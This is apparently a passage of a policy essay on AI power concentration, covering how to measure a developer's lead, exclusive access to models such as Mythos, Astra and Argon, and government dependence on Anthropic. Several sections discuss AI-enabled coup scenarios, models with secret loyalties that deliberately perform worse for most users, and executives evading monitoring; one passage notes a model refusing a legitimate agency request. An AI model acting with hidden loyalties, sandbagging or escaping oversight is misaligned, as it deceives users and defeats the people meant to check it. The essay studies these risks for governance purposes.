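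A developer with a real lead can't make this argument, because no rival has released anything comparable. The relaxation clauses therefore already make a developer's duties depend on its competitors, as a lead trigger would. But they apply only to safeguards that exist for other reasons, and they add no new duty when a rival drops out.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 change

Anthropic's commitments about competitors replaced a broader promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, abandoned that approach. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer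 that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. He charges that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied at length with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting export controls.

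Thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is fair evidence that the company sometimes makes sacrifices for caution, but it doesn't address Calvin's complaint, which was about what Anthropic has promised to do next time.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, answered that complaint more directly in a post published alongside it. He pointed out that the old policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. People still came to believe that the company had committed to pausing, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and he expected public goals and regular risk reports to work better.

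The disagreement depends partly on how much a lone pause would achieve. If Anthropic is less than two months ahead and its rivals carry on, its pause delays more capable AI by less than two months, and then a rival takes the lead. Under an unconditional promise to stop, the company would therefore give up its lead for a very short delay. With a lead of eight months, the same pause could delay more capable AI by eight months. This difference is the best argument for linking the promise to the lead.

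Critics can reply that rivals do respond to what the leader does. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If so, a leader that slows down may take some pressure off everyone else. He also argues that a company can raise its rivals' safety standards by example, which he calls a Race to the Top, and that this works better from first place. Calvin's list includes a blunter comment from Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his November essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

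In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues from this concession that if a company can improve its competitors' conduct from second place, it has less reason to stay in first, and losing the lead to a safety pause matters less than Anthropic's argument assumes. Thezvi also thinks the standards at Anthropic's "top" are badly inadequate, so he doubts that encouraging rivals to race in both speed and safety is worthwhile.

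Anthropic's newer promise is more believable than its old one because the company would have to keep it only when it had enough of a lead to do so. But the promise gives the public very little protection in a close race, when the temptation to compromise on safety is greatest.

### Turning a capability gap into months

To use a lead as a trigger, somebody has to measure it in time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a good starting point because it combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. It estimates each model's capability, C, and each benchmark's difficulty, D, from the pattern of which models do well on which tests. In simplified form:

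expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The points have no natural size, so a gap is meaningful only when divided by how fast competitors are improving.

In September 2026 the frontier was rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a 2-point gap equaled about 1.6 months of progress (2 ÷ 15 × 12).

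A gap this small may reflect only the timing of releases. Suppose two equally good developers each release a model every three months, six weeks apart. Whenever one releases a model, its rival's newest public model is six weeks old and so nearly 2 points behind. Six weeks later the order reverses. A trigger set at one month would switch from one developer to the other with every release, so a regulator would want to set a longer threshold and require the lead to last through several releases.

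If a developer with a 2-point lead lost six weeks of progress (the length of Anthropic's training delay) while its rivals kept going, its lead would shrink by about 1.7 points.

A lead grows quickly if the leading developer speeds up. Suppose the leader starts 2 points ahead and doubles its pace to 30 points a year, while its rivals continue at 15. After six months the leader has gained 15 points and its rivals have gained 7.5, so the gap is 9.5 points, which would take the rivals 7.6 months to cover.

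METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9 times with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, shows how uncertain such a projection would be. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index, so the points may not match exactly, but the multiples can be tried in the same example:

| Leader's pace compared with before | Gap after six months | Lead at rivals' pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.75 points | 4.6 months |
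| 1.9 times | 8.75 points | 7.0 months |
| 2 times | 9.5 points | 7.6 months |
| 2.8 times | 15.5 points | 12.4 months |

A trigger set at six months would apply in three of these four cases, although METR's evidence is compatible with all four. If the rivals doubled their pace too, the gap would stay at 2 points and the lead would shrink to 0.8 months.

The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured forward or backward in time. In the example with a doubled pace, the rivals need 7.6 months to reach the leader's present level, but the leader was at the rivals' present level only 3.8 months ago because it has been moving twice as fast. A regulator relying on past test results would therefore find half the lead. The forward-looking figure is a better measure of power because it estimates how long a government may have to wait for an alternative. However, it requires a forecast,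 which the leader's lawyers will dispute.

Public scores can also hide a lead, because a developer may keep a better model for internal use. Holding a model back for three months hides 3.75 points of progress at the normal pace, or 7.5 points at double that pace. At the normal pace, a developer with a real lead of 2 points would appear to be 1.75 points behind.

METR's findings suggest that something like this may be happening. If Anthropic had been level with its rivals in October 2025, and had then improved at 1.9 times their rate of 15 points a year, it would have been 13.5 points ahead a year later, or nearly 11 months of progress at their rate. Public scores don't show a lead close to that size. Anthropic may have started behind, or its rivals may have sped up too. Unreleased models may also account for part of the difference. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating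 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. METR investigated no other developer, so nobody outside the companies can say which explanation is right.

### Whether a lead would grow by itself

A lead of a few months is more worrying if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, because the leading company could then pull away even if its rivals worked just as hard. The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

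Some researchers at competing companies doubt METR's result. Hyperdimensional's newsletter *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions the objections that Anthropic's redactions leave the public report short of evidence and that the company's growth in capabilities seems to come from even faster growth in its spending on computing power. The cause of the growth matters to rivals because they can buy more chips, but not the results of a year of another company's automated research.

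METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But developers also use compute to run experiments and the AI systems that help their researchers. METR and the sceptics could therefore both be right if Anthropic's AI did much of the extra research and needed a great many chips to run. A rival with enough money could then do the same, so the lead would probably be less durable.

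Forecasts of this effect have been poor. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An Anthropic safety assessment estimated 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's report, which estimated about 2 times. If a rule took effect only once everyone agreed that a lead was compounding, it might start very late.

### Why other measures disagree

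The same lead can look large on one benchmark and small on another. Suppose two models are 10 points apart on Epoch AI's index and *a* is 0.1. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the weaker model, the formula gives scores of 50 and 73 per cent, which looks like a large lead. On a benchmark 40 points easier, the scores are 98 and 99 per cent, and the models look about equal. Leads therefore tend to be hidden on old tests and can be exaggerated on new ones. The index reduces this problem by combining tests of different difficulty, but it can't measure skills that none of them cover.

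A lead can also be measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose the leader's figure is 50 per cent higher than its rival's, and such figures double every four months. The rival would need about 2.3 months to reach the leader's current figure (4 × log₂ 1.5). The same two models might be 1.6 months apart on the index, and both measurements could be correct, because one developer may have concentrated on long programming tasks and the other on mathematics.

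Productivity is a worse guide to a company's lead. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate. Even if the staff's estimates were right, research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. A company that reported its lead in terms of productivity could therefore greatly exaggerate it.

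Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide an outside check on the leading companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Its October 2025 comparison, which used the Capabilities Index, found an average lag of about three months. Much of the difference comes from the method, since the earlier study compared scores on separate tests, while the later one combined many tests and covered a different period. Open developers can also train on the answers of leading closed models, which may improve their models' scores on familiar benchmarks more than their performance on unfamiliar work.

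The three-month figure is still an approximate upper limit on the best released model's average past lead on this index, because its closest competitor, open or closed, can't be further behind than the best open model. But both studies predate the acceleration that METR found, and neither could include unreleased models.

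## Exclusive access to the strongest models

A developer can profit from a model it never sells, and outsiders may not know the model exists. An exclusive-access trigger would depend on who can use the strongest model, for how long and under what restrictions. This design is based on Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups and is not an existing law or company policy.

### The case for measuring access

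Exclusive access is dangerous because it gives a small group stronger AI than everyone else has. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army relies on autonomous drones and robots, and a group whose AI is far better at hacking than anyone else's finds weaknesses in many of them at once. The group then disables some and takes control of others. It might need only a fraction of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. If the army's own engineers had had the same AI a few months earlier, they could have repaired many of the weaknesses first.

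An access trigger could also take into account who inside a company can use its best model, which a lead trigger does not measure. Suppose two developers have equally good models, so neither has a lead. At one, 500 researchers use the best model every day. At the other, AI has replaced the researchers, and only the chief executive and two deputies can use the best model. The second company is more worrying because three people can keep a secret much more easily than 500.

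### Four measures of exclusivity

A regulator could start by counting the independent organisations that can use the model or an equally capable one. A subsidiary of the developer would not count. A partner that could lose access for criticising the developer should probably not count either, because it cannot act as a check. A rival with its own equally capable model should count, because it needs nobody's permission to use it.

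Another measure is the share of the past year in which no outsider could use the developer's best model. This would be better than timing each model from its first serious use inside the company to its release, which can hide a near-permanent advantage. Suppose a developer starts using a new model every four months, in January, May and September, and releases each one three months later. No model stays internal for more than three months, but the company has sole use of its best model for nine months of the year, or 75 per cent.

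The number of people who can use the model without safeguards is harder to interpret. Developers make "helpful-only" versions, which have few of the restrictions that lead a public model to refuse dangerous requests. If 2,000 employees can use such a version, one of them may well misuse it or let a thief gain access. If only three can, theft and misuse by a stranger are less likely, but the concentration of power is more worrying because those three have an advantage over everybody else. A regulator would also need to know whether everyone with access answers to the same boss.

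The last measure is whether any one person can use the model without safeguards or monitoring. Forethought suggests that a chief executive could justify such an exemption by arguing that monitoring slows the work down or creates legal risks. Logs should not count as monitoring if the executive can delete them or dismiss the person who reads them. The amount of computing power available to the exempt person also matters, because senior figures can influence how a company divides its chips and could direct more of them to their own projects.

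### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted programme through which other organisations could use it. Eleven joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software.

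The partners were to use the model for defence, for example by scanning their own code or attacking their own systems to find weak points. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic restricted access to the model because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach this level soon. It wanted to give defenders a head start, and it needed time to build safeguards to block the most dangerous uses.

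In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the new members included power, water and healthcare companies, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access.

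The public had a restricted counterpart, Claude Fable, by June, about two months after the first announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable models offer Mythos-level capabilities with safeguards that block or limit their use in risky areas. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research and Mythos 75.3, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The public therefore now has nearly the same model as vetted users for most work, and the vetted users' exclusive access is mainly to its use in cybersecurity and biology.

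Access to those uses has also widened. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic is moving the Glasswing partners to one called Specialized Access. Accepted teams get what Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* calls "reduced safeguards", so some safeguards still apply. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview did. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, although some security customers can keep an earlier exemption for now.

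### GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI restricted some of its model's functions and released the rest. It had taken a similar approach before, when it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a defensive variant of an earlier model, alongside an expanded trusted access programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*).

OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), selected organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's reason was that Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold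 in its safety framework. The company planned to widen access and relax some cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

The number of users therefore depends on which capability a regulator considers. Anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could soon use Astra to write a legal brief, but very few people could use it to plan a cyberattack. A trigger based only on whether a developer had released a model would treat Astra as public, even though access to the capabilities most relevant to power is restricted.

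### Gemini 4 Argon's short restriction

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first offered it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google also voluntarily offered the US government early access, and wanted testers' feedback before a wider release. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, justified the delay by saying models this capable need a "phased approach".

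The experts used Argon through the Fairwind programme, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as serving selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give the programme's specialised cyber model only to their internal security teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or resell access.

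Google said it would extend Argon first to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, but gave no public date, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The restriction lasted 13 days, until Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that the model was available to everyone.

Google had some reason for caution. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reviews the company's safety report and quotes its finding that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching Google's thresholds for help with serious cyberattacks and biological harm. But thezvi also concludes that Argon, though a substantial advance for Google, is not tempting to use over the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, the security experts briefly had exclusive use of one product, but no capability that the rest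 of the world lacked. An exclusive-access trigger should therefore depend on how a restricted model compares with everything else available.

### Protection or concentration

On the more favourable reading, these restrictions are ordinary caution. A tool that finds flaws in every major operating system would be very useful to criminals, and defenders need time to repair the flaws before criminals have a similar tool. The restrictions were also brief or became looser, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hoard power. Glasswing even reduced one kind of concentrated power, because once a partner repairs a flaw, nobody can exploit it, including people at Anthropic.

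Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access should become narrower and more conditional as a model becomes more capable, more autonomous and more dangerous if misused. Their top tier would be open only to vetted organisations with a legitimate need. Those organisations would identify their users and keep logs, and the operator could withdraw access from anyone who broke the rules.

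The less favourable reading concerns who decides. Toh and Jain want regulators or another independent body to set the tiers, but in all three cases the developer wrote the terms and chose which outsiders qualified. Anthropic decided which banks, hospitals and governments could look for weaknesses in their own systems first. All 11 outside launch partners were American organisations, and several were among the largest companies in the world. A hospital in Kenya that runs much of the same software would benefit from the repairs, but it could not use the model to check the systems that only it uses.

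Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It suggests that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing.

Restricting outsiders also leaves the developer's own people as the main group with full access, which is close to what Davidson and his co-authors warned of. But their warning is about models that surpass top human experts in several fields, and Mythos Preview was still not as good as the best human hackers. The 2026 releases are better evidence that access narrows as Davidson and his co-authors described than that anyone has gained a dangerous amount of power from it.

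A company can restrict a model for good reasons and still end up with an advantage that nobody outside the company can check. The difference between a harmless case and a worrying one would be how the company controls its own senior staff. The Glasswing and Fairwind announcements contain far more detail about the rules for partners than about controls on senior staff.

### Why counting customers misleads

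Suppose a developer gives 50 partners a version of its model that refuses to plan cyberattacks, while its chief executive can use a version that refuses nothing. Although 51 parties have access to the model, only the executive can use it to plan cyberattacks. If the executive decides to break into a rival's computers, the partners can't use their version to work out how the attack might unfold, because it refuses to help.

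Removing the filter would solve only part of the problem. Partners may use these models for limited purposes, mostly to protect their own systems. A bank that uses Mythos to secure its payment software is not checking how Anthropic's executives use the same model, and the arrangement gives it no right to do so.

Partners can also lose access quickly. In June, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and Fable, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations with the government's approval. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can usually cut off a customer too, which helps when the customer is a criminal but is a problem when the customer is the only outsider able to notice that something is wrong.

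The number of copies each party can run also matters. If each of the 50 partners can afford to run 1,000 copies of the model at once, they can run 50,000 in total, spread across separate tasks. An executive who can direct a tenth of a developer's computing power might run several times as many and use them all for one plan.

People with access to the same model may still get unequal help from it. Forethought points out that a model with a secret loyalty could help one person to the best of its ability and deliberately do worse for everyone else. Other customers would believe they had the strongest model, and their tests would make its abilities seem unremarkable.

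The partners still help, because they repair flaws the executive could otherwise exploit, and 200 security teams are more likely than one to notice an attack. But a regulator who wanted to know whether anyone could act as a check on the developer would have to count only organisations that can use the model without filters and have permission to investigate the developer.

Government evaluators are the outsiders who come closest to having a developer's own access to its strongest models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. One institute with this access is probably a better check on a developer than 50 customers with a filtered product. The institute could study what Astra was capable of, but its tests would not reveal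 how OpenAI's executives used the model.

### A trigger that does not punish caution

Every model is exclusive on the day its training ends, so a trigger needs a minimum period. Suppose, for illustration, that a law applied once a highly capable model had gone 90 days with fewer than three independent organisations able to use it. Argon would not have met this condition, because its restriction ended after 13 days. Whether Mythos Preview would have met it depends on how the law defined use. If every partner counted, it would not have, since about 50 organisations had access from the start. If only organisations with unfiltered access and the right to investigate Anthropic counted, it might well have met the condition in early July.

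The main objection to such a law is that it would burden careful companies. A developer that kept a dangerous model from the public for six months would face new duties that it could have avoided by releasing the model to everybody on the first day. This would give careful companies a reason to release their models early, which could be disastrous if a model could help people make biological weapons.

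This is a strong argument against any duty that a developer could escape only by releasing its model widely, but a much weaker one against a duty to admit inspectors. The law could require the developer to give two or three independent evaluators unfiltered access, to log its executives' use of the model, and to let the evaluators read the logs. The developer could still keep the model from the public for as long as it liked. The evaluators could work on the developer's own servers, so they would not create extra copies to steal. Their access would have to be a legal right, because otherwise the developer could end it as soon as they found something embarrassing.

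A company could still recruit friendly partners to stay above the minimum number. The law could reduce this risk by excluding organisations that the developer owns, funds or supplies with most of their income, but letting a public body choose the evaluators would be safer.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed that a finding about how capable OpenAI's technology was would change who had rights to it. Under the early terms, Microsoft's licence covered only what OpenAI built before it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. If the board had made that decision, OpenAI could have used the new system, but Microsoft would have had no right to it.

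Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Those rights would be exclusive only until the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. That confirmation would now have widened access, because OpenAI could have licensed its technology to others while Microsoft kept its rights.

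In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI condition from their deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explains that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, although they still launch first on Microsoft's. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20 per cent of its own sales of OpenAI's models. The immediate cause was commercial, as OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract.

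Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported in late July that the companies had revised the deal again. But the April terms had already ended Microsoft's exclusive access, the change he describes, so he was probably reporting the April revision.

Exclusivity in this contract concerned who could license and sell the technology. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT while Microsoft's rights were exclusive, and ending those rights did not give the public a more capable model. The history is more useful as a warning about triggers that depend on a disputed finding. With a great deal of money at stake, the two companies first moved the decision from OpenAI's board to independent experts, then replaced it with fixed dates. Fixed dates are easy to apply, but they stay the same even if the technology becomes dangerous sooner than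 expected.

Microsoft may still be a better check on OpenAI than an ordinary customer, because its current licence gives it a right to the models for several years and it has enough computing power to run them at scale. But Microsoft is also a major shareholder that profits from OpenAI's growth, so it has less reason than a rival to expose a problem there.

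## Dependence between one developer and one government

A government can act as a check on a developer, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. But it can also be the customer with the most to gain from AI that nobody else has. If a developer and a government need each other badly enough, neither has much reason to restrain the other. A mutual-dependence trigger would impose duties when that happens. No law contains such a trigger, and the design here draws on published proposals and government purchasing rules.

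### Three situations behind one phrase

People who worry about a "single government client" may have any of three situations in mind, and each gives power to a different party.

| Situation | Possible measure | Whose power it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A developer earns most of its income from one government | That government's share of the developer's revenue, including sales through contractors | The government's power over the developer |
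| A government relies on one developer | The months it would need to replace that developer in critical work | The developer's power over the government |
| A government alone receives the strongest or least restricted model | The months of sole access, and the restrictions lifted for that customer | The government's power over everyone else |

Suppose a developer earns 60 per cent of its $10 billion revenue from one government. Officials can threaten to withdraw that money, so the developer will find their requests hard to refuse. If the government also buys from three other developers and could move the work to them within a month, the developer has no leverage over it. Now suppose another developer earns only 2 per cent of its revenue from the government, but its model plans all the army's supplies and would take a year to replace. This developer could demand very favourable terms.

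A mutual-dependence trigger would apply only if each side depended on the other, for example if the government provided more than half of the developer's revenue and would need more than six months to replace the developer. A government's sole access to an unrestricted model is a separate matter, because the government could get that access without paying the developer.

Revenue is the easiest of these to measure. Listed American companies already have to disclose any customer that brings in a tenth or more of their revenue. Replacement time is harder to measure because officials may not know it. They could find out by running a critical system without its usual supplier for a week during an exercise.

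### Forethought's multiple-provider rule

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems, including military ones, from several independent providers, mainly because a model could have secret loyalties. A single compromised model can be copied into every drone and command system that uses it, whereas a human conspirator has to recruit soldiers one at a time. The model can also help build compromised successors.

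Suppose each supplier independently has a 2 per cent chance of delivering a secretly disloyal model. An army with one supplier then has a 2 per cent chance that all its AI is disloyal. Under the rule, with three suppliers, that chance falls to 0.0008 per cent (0.02³), but the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises to about 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³). The chance that two or more are disloyal is about 0.12 per cent.

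The army therefore accepts a higher chance of a partial betrayal in exchange for a much lower chance of a total one. This is a good trade only if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones. Three suppliers would not help much if one of them ran all the communications and could keep the loyal systems from intervening.

The calculation also assumes that the suppliers don't share a weakness. Three companies could be compromised together if they trained their models on answers from the same model or rented servers from the same cloud provider. And a president who can command all three companies' systems doesn't need any of them to be secretly loyal. Forethought therefore pairs the rule with another, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

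The rule would be expensive. The government would have to vet three companies, test three models every time one of them changed, and train staff on all of them. Some units would have to use the second- or third-best model, which could get people killed in a war if that model was much worse than the best one.

### The case for one trusted supplier

Security officials have reasons to prefer a single supplier. Each additional company gives more employees access to secrets and adds another set of servers from which a spy could steal a model. Vetting is also slow, and the Pentagon took 18 months to approve Anthropic for top-secret work. With one supplier, a small team of government experts could study one family of models closely instead of three superficially. Systems from one supplier may also work together more reliably.

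This argument is reasonable for a narrow use, such as one highly classified intelligence program, where a leak is the greatest danger, but it is much weaker for an entire army. Calling a supplier "trusted" presumes that the government can tell whether a model is loyal. If it could do so reliably, secret loyalties would pose little threat however many suppliers there were. A sole supplier also gains the power to refuse the government's requests, which became the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic in 2026.

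### The terms that Anthropic would not drop

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail, with emails and internal memos from both sides. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

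In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, too many for human staff to read together, and an AI could read them all in a day.

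The Department did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations its product could support. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

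Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws, and the Department then told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Department's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic could disable or alter during a war. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the Department's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Department had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

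A better argument for the Department doesn't depend on sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know that it will work. But this is a reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Department do. It doesn't explain why a contractor that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

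Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic does not allow its software to be used for weapons development or battlefield management. Judge Lin found that the dispute had narrowed to two restrictions, so he may have been thinking of the company's ordinary commercial terms.

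### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. But she stressed that the Department could still choose another supplier.

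The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, this designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The majority also decided that the Department's failure to follow the required procedures had not affected the outcome.

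According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required malicious intent.

Judge Lin had found both incidents unpersuasive. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it learned of it. The complaint about the operation came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. The incidents show that a model can refuse a legitimate request, which is an operational risk, but they are weak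 evidence that Anthropic was more dangerous than other suppliers.

Both rulings remain in force. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, and says it has now done so (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

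### What the other developers agreed to

The Department had alternatives to Anthropic and had not settled on one supplier. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that summer it made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that had the same limit. These amounts are maximums, so they don't show how much the Department used each company's models.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. OpenAI announced a deal with the Department around the time the break with Anthropic became public. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He runs a competitor of OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge of the contract.

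The OpenAI deal shows how the multiple-provider rule can conflict with another Forethought proposal, that developers write rules against coups into their terms for government customers. If a government has four suppliers and three accept any lawful use, the fourth can refuse only by giving up the business. Competition among suppliers therefore makes an honest refusal less effective, even though it reduces the danger of a secret loyalty.

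Forethought proposes that governments require such protections through procurement rules and legislation, so that every supplier has to include them. The protections would also need some means of enforcement. Anthropic had no way to enforce its two restrictions, because it could neither detect a breach nor stop one. An independent inspector with access to the Department's logs would be a better check than contractual restrictions like these.

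### Which kinds of dependence were present

Anthropic did not depend on the Department for most of its income. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year if spread evenly. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company raised $81.3 billion in November by listing its shares, about 400 times the agreement's full value.

But the government could threaten far more income than it provided. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors and other customers might also leave. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns. A measure of dependence on a government should therefore include the revenue officials could drive away as well as what they pay directly. Judge Lin's ruling reduced the revenue at risk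 by blocking the boycott, so courts also affect how dependent a company is.

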